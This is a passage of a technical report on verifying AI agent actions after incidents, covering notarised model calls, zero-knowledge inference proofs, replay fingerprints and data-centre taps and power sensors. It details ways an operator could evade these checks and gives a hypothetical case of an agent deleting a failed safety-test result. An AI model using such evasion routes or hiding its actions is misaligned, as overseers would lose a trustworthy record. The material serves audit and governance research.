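A notarised call proves little about an agent unless the investigator knows what the agent was supposed to call. VET therefore gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools, with the information needed to check each one. The entry for a notarised service contains its web address, the notary's public key and the protocol version. It also contains hashes of two rules, one for turning the agent's text into a web request and one for turning the reply back into text.

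The hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier, so changing the model or the notary produces a different agent. Someone outside the company must have held this hash before the incident. Otherwise, the operator could write a document afterwards to match whatever proofs it had.

To check a run, the investigator verifies the proof for each step and then confirms that the steps fit together, for example that the price in the prompt is the price the data service returned. Grigor and colleagues prove that these checks are enough under their assumptions. If the steps fit together but the run is false, at least one step's proof must be forged. If an operator has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of forging any one proof, its chance of faking a run of 32 steps is at most 32 in a billion.

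The theorem's guarantee holds only against attackers that every component can resist. If one tool's proof comes from an enclave and the operator can break enclaves, the combined proof no longer guarantees the run, however well the notary protected the other steps.

### One trading decision

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade to test the method. Its decisions follow this sequence:

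1. The agent requests cryptocurrency prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a prediction market. An enclave relay, a small program in protected hardware, forwards the requests and signs what comes back.
2. The harness puts the data into a prompt and sends it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 over a notarised connection.
3. The model replies with a trade, and the notary signs its commitment to the exchange.
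4. The harness turns the reply into an order and submits it to CoW Swap, a cryptocurrency exchange, together with the collected proofs.
5. Anyone can then check the proofs and compare the order with the model's reply.

If the operator changed "sell" to "buy" after the reply, the order would no longer match the reply. If it invented a price, the price in the prompt would not match the relay's signed data.

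Selective disclosure weakens this check. The operator may hide parts of the prompt as trade secrets, and a hidden passage could contain an instruction to buy a particular coin, even though the model's reply would still be genuine. An investigator should insist on seeing the whole prompt except the account password.

### What notarisation costs

The tests ran on Google's cloud, mostly with a notary about 5 milliseconds away. Each message had a 500-byte request and a one-kilobyte reply. The first design kept one session open for the whole conversation. It took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages and could not handle many more before exhausting the notary's capacity. The improved design opened a new session for each message while the previous session was still in progress. This cut the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

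| Model | Direct call | Enclave relay | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Grigor and colleagues report that a notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. That holds for first messages and for the average over a Claude Haiku session, about 2.3 times. By the 32nd message, only Claude Sonnet was still below three times, and Ministral 3B took nearly eight times as long. These comparisons probably exaggerate the slowdown for later messages somewhat, because the baseline was a single short direct call, and a direct call with a long history would also take longer.

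The overhead grows as an agent works, because the agent resends its whole history at every step and notarising outgoing text takes a lot of data. TLSNotary estimated that, with its 2025 upgrade, the client would upload about 25 megabytes per session plus 10 megabytes for every kilobyte it sent. If the takeover bid and the rest of the prompt came to 50 kilobytes, the client would upload about 525 megabytes at each step. The researchers' own notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction, so a coding agent with a long history would soon exceed the limit.

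The delay hardly matters for a trading agent that makes occasional decisions. VeriTrade took an average of 5.8 seconds per decision with a notarised model call and 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the enclave relay.

TLSNotary announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026. Its *Introduction* lists support for TLS 1.2 only, and the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary* marks work on the newer TLS 1.3 as paused. TLSNotary therefore cannot yet notarise connections to services that accept only TLS 1.3.

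### Enclave relays and faster notaries

An enclave relay is much quicker because it makes the request itself and signs the result, with no joint computation. In the tests, it added between 1% and 20% to the time of a direct call. But the relay handles the password, prompt and reply in readable form, so their secrecy depends on the hardware.

Peer, a company that verifies payments for cryptocurrency trades, recently moved from a notary-like system to an AWS enclave, which cut verification from about thirty seconds to under one second. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) argues that the move made Peer's signatures harder to forge but weakened its customers' privacy. TLSNotary acknowledges that it is not neutral. Its concession about forgery is more useful to an investigator than its point about privacy, because a regulator needs to know whether the record is genuine. The client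 whose bid might pass through the relay has more reason to worry about privacy.

Because of the physical attacks on enclaves, a company other than the operator should host the relay.

An operator can also run the notary in an enclave. The notary still cannot read the traffic, and its owner cannot easily misuse the signing key. In VET's tests, the enclave increased the time for a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

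*Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes TLSNotary's faster alternative to joint computation. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy that it cannot read. Afterwards the client supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the traffic came from a genuine session, without revealing the keys. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), proxy mode took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on simulated home and mobile connections, and joint computation took 3.6 to 14.5 seconds. Proxy mode assumes that nobody can redirect the notary's connection to a fake server, and TLSNotary recommends joint computation when the client may be dishonest.

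For an investigator, though, the proxy has the advantage of making the connection itself, so it can record which services the agent contacted and when. A notary in the slower mode can work without identifying the service.

### What a suspect operator could do

The consultancy's easiest option is to keep the harmful call outside the system. If the agent sent the 14:07 email over an ordinary connection, no proof of it exists, but every proof from the rest of the afternoon still verifies. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET's guarantees cover only the outputs an operator delivers. The operator chooses what goes into a collection of proofs, so Zhao's argument about logs applies to it too.

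An operator can also run many sessions and show only one. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. If VeriTrade's model recommended buying a certain coin one time in five, an operator that wanted to buy would have an 89% chance of getting that answer at least once in ten attempts. It could then publish only the proof for that attempt. It could also test different prompts over ordinary connections, find one that reliably produced the desired answer, and notarise only the final run.

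Old proofs cause a similar problem, because VET does not establish that a proof is recent. The researchers suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers. This would stop an operator from presenting an old decision as a current one, but the operator could still repeat the decision until it got a result it liked.

A notary that keeps a record of its sessions could expose some of this. If VeriTrade had promised one decision an hour and the notary had counted ten sessions in an hour, the operator would have to explain the other nine. The notary could not supply their contents, because it holds only cryptographic commitments.

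To guard against collusion with the notary, TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, each signing a separate session. This works for a bank balance, which the client can look up again with each notary, but it works badly for an agent, because a second session with the model may produce a different reply and repeating an order would place it twice. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role in one session among several parties, but TLSNotary considers this not yet practical.

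Finding an independent notary may also be difficult. The VET benchmark used a public notary run by TLSNotary's developers, but they have since shut it down, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. If an operator runs its own notary, an investigator should not accept the notarisation as evidence.

Companies that route agents' requests to model providers might be suitable notaries. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a system, *TrustedARI*, in which the agent and the router jointly act as one TLS client. The router contributes its account password and checks the usage it bills for, but cannot read the prompt or reply. It would have a commercial reason to count every call, and the agent could not use the router's account without the router's participation. However, Li and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol, and an operator could still open its own account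 elsewhere.

The method works best against invented replies. If the session is notarised and the notary is honest, an operator could not present an invented statement, like the one Dai and colleagues had a harness add, as the provider's reply. The consultancy could also prove that the model had named the client as recipient, which would direct suspicion toward the harness or an employee.

### Services that sign their own records

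A notary would be unnecessary if services signed their own records. Figuera proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt containing hashes of the request and the result, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it in a public log. The operator cannot forge such a receipt or remove it from the log. If the consultancy is both owner and operator, only it can decrypt the receipts. But each receipt has a readable label containing a hash of the agent's access token, so a regulator who obtained the token could count the receipts and see which services had issued them.

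Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A service that colluded with the operator could also sign a false receipt, and an agent that used only services that don't issue receipts would leave none.

Some model providers attach a "signature" to tool calls, but for a different purpose. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, its Gemini models attach one to a tool call, and the harness sends it back with the tool's result so that the model can continue correctly. When Gemini makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. The signature is an encrypted string for Google's own systems, with no public key for a regulator to check it with. The regulator would have to ask Google whether the string was genuine and tied to the exact recipient and attachment in the consultancy's log.

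A provider could instead sign a hash of each request and reply, together with the time and a running number for the account, and publish the key for checking the signatures. The operator could then prove the content of the model's replies without a notary, even after the provider deleted its stored copies. Gaps in the numbers would reveal calls that the operator had withheld. Signing would take far less computation than joint encryption, and providers already run the servers that would do it.

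### When the operator also runs the model

Notarisation proves which server sent a reply, but not how the server produced it. For example, the VET benchmark reached GPT-4o through an intermediary called RedPill. Notarising such a session would prove what RedPill sent, but an investigator would have to trust RedPill that GPT-4o wrote it.

If the operator is also the model provider, it controls both ends of the connection. In the Hugging Face case, an honest notary could have certified only that one OpenAI computer had sent certain text to another. OpenAI could have made its server return any reply, and a signature from that server would have had the same weakness. VET excludes this case by assuming that the operator and the services do not collude.

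Connections from the developer's agents to other companies would still be worth notarising, although those companies may keep their own logs. To verify the model's part in the run, an investigator would need evidence that the stated model had computed the reply.

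## Proving or repeating the model's computation

Suppose the consultancy runs a downloaded model on its own machines, so there is no connection to an outside provider that a notary could join. This time its log contains the email. According to the log, the model answered a prompt at 14:07 with a request to send the bid to the rival, and the consultancy blames the model. The regulator suspects that an employee sent the email and that somebody added the model's reply to the log afterwards.

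A model is a fixed set of numbers and a procedure for combining them, so the regulator can in principle check whether a particular model gives a particular reply to a prompt. The consultancy could prove the arithmetic cryptographically or let the regulator spot-check it, or the regulator could rerun the model. Attested hardware requires less computation, but the regulator has to trust the hardware.

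Developers have their own reasons to want such evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that an auditor could check whether the model in use is the one outsiders evaluated. It adds that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

### Turning a model into equations

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, in this case the model's weights. The developer first commits to the weights by building a Merkle tree over them and publishing its root. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), an auditor then supplies a prompt, receives a reply and a proof, and accepts the reply only if the proof fits the published commitment.

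To make the proof, the operator writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. For example, if a neuron has inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 4, the equation is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. For steps that are not sums or products, the operator typically proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, *zkComposer*, 2026).

These systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at twelve. With a prime of 7, for example, 3 × 4 comes to 5, so an operator could pass off a false result as true. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by proving a limit on the size of every quantity, so that none can wrap.

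A long text can produce hundreds of billions of values, too many for anyone to check the equations one by one. The verifier therefore multiplies the error in each equation by a random number, and the operator has to show that the results sum to zero. The sum is always zero if every equation holds, but if even one is false, it is zero only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. The operator proves the sum through a procedure called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier contributes a new random number and the number of terms halves, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only a few values, which the operator opens against its commitments. To keep the weights secret, the operator masks these values with further random numbers.

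In practice, a hash of everything the operator has sent so far replaces the verifier's random numbers. This produces a file that anyone can check later, even after the developer has deleted the model. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in 10^31 per attempt.

### How fast proofs have become

The 2024 system zkLLM could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. For years, proofs of this kind had been too slow to be practical. Sanjaya and colleagues tested another system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove the computation for 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which the model had processed in 0.095 seconds. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts.

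Some estimates of proving time were too high. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculated from zkLLM's timings that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove, assuming that the operator would repeat the whole job for every token. But an operator needs to commit to the weights only once, and Sable proves all the tokens of a reply together.

Solberg gives figures for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

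| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (November 2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Hardware | One data-centre GPU, an Nvidia A100 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | One Nvidia H100 |
| Proving time | Under 15 minutes | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
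| Proof size | 183 kB for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents in rented GPU time, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. That expense and checking time would be acceptable to a regulator for a single disputed tool call, but proving everything an agent does would multiply the operator's computing bill.

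FlashProve handles a much larger model, but by default its proof covers only the first token the model chooses after the given text, and a tool call has dozens of tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. These details come from Solberg, who built the competing system, so they may present FlashProve unfavorably.

Each Sable proof reveals a few of the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. This does not matter for the consultancy's model, which anyone can download. A developer with an unreleased model would need a system that hides the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to full replies from a commercial service, including tool calls and hidden instructions, but so far its complete proofs cover only small models.

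### What a proof would establish about the 14:07 request

A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the point at which the model stopped. The consultancy therefore could not prove a reply if somebody had changed the recipient in the log or cut the reply short. With FlashProve, if the model had asked to send the email and then asked an employee to confirm the address first, the consultancy could remove the request for confirmation and still have a valid proof of the shorter reply.

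The proof applies only to a special version of the model. Models normally compute with rounded decimals, which Sable replaces with whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same first choice of token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. The two versions of newer models scored within two percentage points of each other on general-knowledge and mathematics tests, so the conversion does little harm to quality. But even a small difference in wording makes the proof fail. If the consultancy was running the ordinary version at 14:07, it may be unable to prove an honest log. A missing proof therefore counts against an operator only if the operator had been running the provable version all along, which a regulator would have to require in advance.

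An operator can also exploit the randomness in a model's output. The model chooses among likely tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Sable derives the seed partly from a number that the customer supplies, so that the company running the model cannot pick it. But the consultancy is both the customer and the company running the model, so it could still repeat the run until the model named the rival, as an operator can with notarised sessions. To prevent this, an outside party would have to supply the number and count abandoned requests.

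### Checking random paths through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposes checking only a small sample of the arithmetic.

1. The operator runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over its internal values, and sends the root along with the reply.
2. The investigator sends a random number that selects a path through the network. The path starts at one output value, continues to one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the prompt.
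3. The operator reveals the values on the path, everything that fed into them and the weights involved, with an inclusion proof for each.
4. The investigator recomputes each value on the path.

The operator has to commit to its values before it learns which path will be checked, or it could falsify all the values off that path. Checking isolated values would be simpler but works badly, because the early layers of two similar models produce nearly the same values. A path always includes the late layers, where models differ most.

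The guarantee is statistical and applies to an operator that secretly ran a different model. Such an operator could escape detection if the two models had similar internal values despite giving different replies, or if the path missed the differences. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the overall chance of escape is at most the sum of the chances of these two events. If the first were 1% and the second 2%, at most 3% of substitutions would go unnoticed. To estimate the real chances, they used 25 texts to compare Llama-2-7B with a version of it trained for conversation, and every path they tested showed a difference. The sample is small, but the test is fairly demanding because the two models are closely related.

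The method is very cheap. Anchuri and colleagues timed it against zkLLM on the same computer with Llama-2-7B.

| | zkLLM | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 388.3 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| Proof size | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |

Proving was more than 60,000 times faster. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for a model and text of the same size, so random paths are probably still about a thousand times faster than the best full proofs.

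Unfortunately, the guarantee does not cover the forgery that the regulator suspects, in which the consultancy ran the right model and then changed one word of its reply. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that an operator free to alter anything could confine the change to a single value. Checking one path would detect that change with a probability of at most 1 in N, where N is the number of values in the widest layer. If N were 4,096, the regulator would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance of detecting it. In one test, the researchers swapped the model's most and least likely tokens and then adjusted the internal values to fit. Every attempt left detectable errors, which is encouraging but shows only that the researchers' own attack failed.

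The method also suits a live audit better than an inquiry months later, because the consultancy needs the exact internal values it committed to in order to answer a challenge. In the Llama-2-7B test, these came to about 50 million numbers for a text of 64 tokens, or roughly 100 MB at two bytes each. If the consultancy recomputed the values instead of storing them, tiny rounding differences could change the hashes and make it fail even if it had been honest.

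*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses full cryptographic proofs, but only for a random selection of layers. The paper reports only a single run on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

### Why the same model gives different results

The regulator could also download the consultancy's model and run it on the logged prompt, but even an accurate log can fail this test.

Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A GPU performs billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling.

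Rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but occasionally two tokens are almost tied and a rounding difference decides between them. Everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different replies.

An operator can avoid most of this variation by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. A second run on the same type of chip should then match the first exactly. If the consultancy and the regulator's expert still got different results, they could quickly find the cause with a procedure described by Anchuri and colleagues. The two parties commit to their intermediate results, then repeatedly halve the part of the computation where they disagree. For a computation of a million steps,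 this takes about 20 rounds and leaves a judge only one step to check. The procedure identifies the right answer if at least one party is honest.

Few operators use such software, because it limits their choice of hardware and programs. Without it, the investigator has to decide how much difference is normal.

### Fingerprints of internal values

The investigator can feed the logged prompt and reply into the model together and examine what it computes at each position, instead of having it write a new reply. Because the logged tokens are fixed, an early difference cannot change the tokens that follow. This is also faster, since the model can process all the tokens at once.

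TOPLOC relies on this kind of rerun. While generating a reply, the operator saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer every 32 tokens. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes. The investigator recomputes the values and compares them in two parts, much like numbers in scientific notation: the exponent, which gives the rough size, and the digits. Ong and colleagues reject a reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

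| What changed between the two runs | Exponents that differed, of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or software | 28 at most |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| The model | 125 at least |

In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method rejected no honest runs and accepted no altered ones. They set the limits after examining the honest runs, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than the wide gap between honest and altered runs. That gap is much narrower for subtler changes. The researchers found it hard to distinguish a model running at 8-bit precision from one at 16-bit, and they expect slight retraining or small changes to a prompt to be hard to detect as well.

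However, TOPLOC cannot show whether the 14:07 request is genuine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints prove the model processed a text, not that it wrote the text. A consultancy employee could write the request by hand, run it through the genuine model once and save valid fingerprints.

### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the model's choice of words directly and needs the seed from the original run. Common software for running models gives each possible token a score, adds random noise generated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. An investigator with the same seed can generate the same noise, so they should nearly always get the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

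For each token in the log, the investigator calculates a margin, which is the highest total the investigator gets for any token minus the total for the logged token. The margin is zero if the logged token has the highest total. Suppose the log shows the rival where the recipient's address begins, and the investigator gets 12.40 for the client and 12.39 for the rival. The margin is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the rival's total is 7.10, the margin is 5.30, and rounding is a poor explanation. The margin is infinite if the model's settings would have excluded the logged token.

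Karvonen and colleagues measured how much text they needed to detect changes to a model with at most 1% false alarms. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit precision from the original. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one model, the basic version of the method couldn't detect the smallest changes because of differences between types of GPU, but a version that gave more weight to rare large margins could.

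They also tested a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, which detected the 4-bit model with just two tokens. Its weakness, like TOPLOC's, is that it does not check who chose the words.

A tool call of perhaps 50 tokens is too short for Token-DiFR to reveal that the consultancy had used a compressed model. The regulator could instead run the test on everything the agent wrote that afternoon. One very large margin could expose a forged address even in a short call, but Karvonen and colleagues tested persistent faults rather than single forged words, so nobody knows how reliable this would be.

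If the consultancy didn't keep the seed, the regulator can still calculate how likely the model was to name the rival. A probability of one in a million would be strong evidence of forgery, but one in five would be inconclusive.

All these reruns require the weights, which METR lacked for the main model in the Hugging Face case. To keep this option, a regulator would have to require developers to preserve a model after an incident or deposit a copy with someone else.

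### How many outputs to rerun

A regulator investigating one email should rerun just that one tool call. If it wants to know whether the log contains other false entries, it can rerun a random sample. If it picks each output independently with probability f, and m outputs are false, it misses each false output with probability 1 − f and catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. With a 5% sample and 20 false outputs, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

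| False outputs | Chance that a 5% sample catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well against an operator that routinely uses a cheaper model, but badly against one that forges a single entry. The formula also assumes that a rerun always detects a false output. If it detects one only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 20 false outputs falls to 40%.

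The operator must not be able to predict which results will be checked. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project whose organisers trained a model partly on computers they did not control. They checked some of the work with TOPLOC, paid for valid work and penalised invalid work. The computers' owners did not know which results would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them. A regulator could create the same incentive with fines.

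In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) calculates that if n random outputs all pass, an investigator can be 95% confident that the share of false outputs is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 59 outputs, that is about 5%. Zhou also compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in how consistently they repeated their own outputs, so an investigator would have to set the tolerance for each model separately. When several agents pass work to one another and nobody can replay one agent's output, the check fails for every agent after it.

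### What the operator has to fix in advance

All these methods check a reply against a particular model and prompt. If the consultancy can choose either one after the complaint, it can make a false account pass the check.

After the complaint, the consultancy could retrain a copy of the model until it named the rival in response to the logged prompt, then claim that this copy had been running at 14:07. A proof would verify and a rerun would match. A commitment to the weights made before the incident prevents this. If anyone can download the model, the regulator can compute the commitment itself. A developer with a secret model would have to give a commitment to an outside party when it began using the model. Solberg insists that the verifier must never get the commitment from the company running the model. The same applies to the sampling settings and any tables the proof relies on.

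The consultancy could also keep the genuine model and rewrite the prompt. If it added a line giving the rival's address as the client's, the model might well ask to send the bid there. The reply would come from the genuine model, but nobody gave the model that prompt at 14:07. The consultancy should therefore anchor the prompt, the reply and the seed together, soon after each run.

Even then, an anchor at 14:10 shows only that the text existed by that time. The same calculation gives the same result whenever someone performs it, so a proof doesn't show when the calculation was done. Solberg considers it harmless for a company to reuse an old proof for a repeated prompt. That is true for a customer who wants a correct answer, but a regulator needs to know what happened that afternoon.

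A valid proof, like a notarised reply, does not show whether the harness sent the email or whether the consultancy left out other runs. To find a run the operator never disclosed, an investigator needs evidence of what the operator's machines were doing, such as traffic that an outside monitor captured for later re-execution.

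## Outside monitoring of a developer's own data centre

When a developer runs its own model in its own data centre and its agents act only on internal systems, no other company has a record of what the agents did. An investigator then has to work from data assembled by the developer's staff, as METR did at OpenAI. Outsiders can have their own record only if they installed recording equipment in the data centre beforehand.

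Proposals for such equipment come mostly from research on international agreements, since a country may refuse to restrict its AI companies unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, that developers keep enough records to show inspectors which training run produced them, and that governments monitor chip supplies so that nobody can build up a large secret stock. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extended the idea from training to the large-scale use of models, by which they mean thousands of chips running for several months.

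Treaty inspectors mainly want to know how much computing a data centre did and what kind. Equipment that works well for them may be little help to someone investigating an incident, who wants to know what one agent did at a particular time.

### A recorder on the network cables

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device built around taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds the later inspection. Together, the two designs work like this:

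1. The device overwrites parts of outgoing packets in which the developer could hide a message, such as arbitrary numbers in their headers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
2. It hashes the contents of the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting them.
3. Only the hashes go to the investigators. The fibre that carries them is split, so the developer receives the same hashes, and both sides note when they arrive.
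4. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the device is sending nothing else. It stores the traffic and a list of what each group of hashes covers.
5. Later, the investigators choose some of the hashes and demand the matching data.
6. The developer loads the data into an isolated cluster inside its own facility. Each side has its own computers there, which check the data against the hashes and rerun the model on the recorded prompts.
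7. If the two sides' computers agree, the cluster releases a result in a format that both sides accepted beforehand.

The design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. For example, the device overwrites packet headers with random numbers, and if one side chose those numbers, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters, some of which are just two glass fibres fused together.

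If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the inspection outright. The tap is a major improvement on an anchored log because it hashes the traffic whether or not the harness logged anything. The developer could still destroy the data, but the hash would remain as evidence that they had existed.

### One deleted test result

Suppose an AI developer's agent is compiling the results of a safety test and deletes a failed result at 14:07. The model runs on a GPU server, the harness runs on an ordinary server, and the results are stored on a third server, all in the same building. A tap's location determines what it records.

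| Event | Tap on the building's outside connection | Tap on the GPU server's connection | Tap on the storage server's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness sends the prompt to the model | No | Yes | No |
| Model asks to delete the result | No | Yes | No |
| Harness sends the delete command | No | No | Yes |
| Storage server confirms the deletion | No | No | Yes |
| Harness tells the model what happened | No | Yes, as the harness reports it | No |

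Cankaya and colleagues mainly propose a tap on the building's outside connection, which would miss the whole episode. They designed it to monitor traffic between a model and outside customers and to stop a developer from getting the results of secret work out. They note that taps could also go deeper inside the network. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* puts them on the connections of smaller groups of GPU servers, where they would capture the model's request. Proving the deletion itself would take another tap at the storage server. If the harness and the file were on the same machine, no tap would record the command because it would never cross a cable.

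If the investigators have taps at both servers, they can demand all the traffic from 14:00 to 14:10, because they know roughly when the deletion happened. A random sample would almost certainly miss the deletion, which might affect only a few hashes. In the most demanding scenario that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs produces 200 million hashes a second, or about 17 trillion a day.

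Rerunning the prompt would then show whether the model the developer says it used had requested the deletion. Rounding differences need not prevent this, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports reproducing outputs exactly without identical hardware. The developer couldn't rewrite the prompt afterwards to justify the request, because the investigators would already hold the original prompt's hash.

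If the servers encrypt their internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted version, and the data can be read later only if the developer keeps the keys. The isolated cluster is meant to disclose as little as possible, perhaps only that the data passed. But a regulator investigating a deleted test result would need to read the prompt and the reply, so the rules would have to allow that access after an incident.

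### Measuring power

Computing uses energy, so investigators can put a meter on the power supply and get a measurement that the developer's software can't falsify. But the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, on an Nvidia A100 GPU, the most energy-intensive kind of operation tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. A developer could do its declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy it saved for hidden work.

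In a demonstration, researchers hid work equal to 41% of what the GPU could have done in the time, while using the same energy as a run of the declared work alone. In theory, the energy meter could miss hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the GPU's capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With further information and assumptions, the limit falls to 5.9%, but investigators would need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use.

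Power use is a better guide to the kind of computing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was much harder to detect when they disguised it by mixing small updates into ordinary use. A detector trained only on three other disguises caught between 48% and 88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

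Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an operator had declared and looked for departures from it. The method found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator can keep the detector from noticing hidden training by secretly training a model while the investigators make their reference recording. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of declared work made one form of hidden training undetectable, and no alarm revealed the problem. Kimpson used one GPU and a small model, and didn't test an operator that adapts to the detector.

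None of this would help much with the deleted test result, because a model uses power in about the same way whether it outputs a command to delete a file or to save one. At most, the sensor could show that a GPU was busy when the developer had said it was idle, which would be a good reason to ask about an undisclosed run.

### Chip logs, inspections and staff

Logging inside the chips could reveal more. Baker and colleagues think built-in security features could eventually offer the most transparency about how developers use AI chips, although the technical problems are unsolved and insecure chips might need replacing. Shavit's snapshots would help establish which model was on a chip, but not what an agent did with it. A fuller log could include the request to delete the result, but the harness carries out that request on another machine, so the GPU's log couldn't confirm the deletion.

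On-site inspectors can count machines and look for a cable that bypasses the taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear technology to weapons. The comparison has limited use after an agent incident, because a GPU that ran a harmful agent looks like any other GPU. An inspector would have to copy the relevant disks and memory before the developer reused them.

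Staff may know things that no sensor can record, such as why somebody changed a log or whether the company has a second cluster. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use, but that how well they work depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on whether those people can lie convincingly. At Cruise, more than 100 employees had information about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials that morning, so a protected way to report it might have worked quickly. Staff can tell investigators much less if nobody was watching the agent.

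| Evidence | Amount or kind of computing | Particular agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Whether the declared work accounts for the traffic | Prompts, replies and commands that cross a tapped cable |
| Chip logs | Which models and programs ran on the chip | The model's requests, but not whether the harness carried them out |
| Power sensors | The kind of work, and a loose limit on the amount | None, except that a machine was busy |
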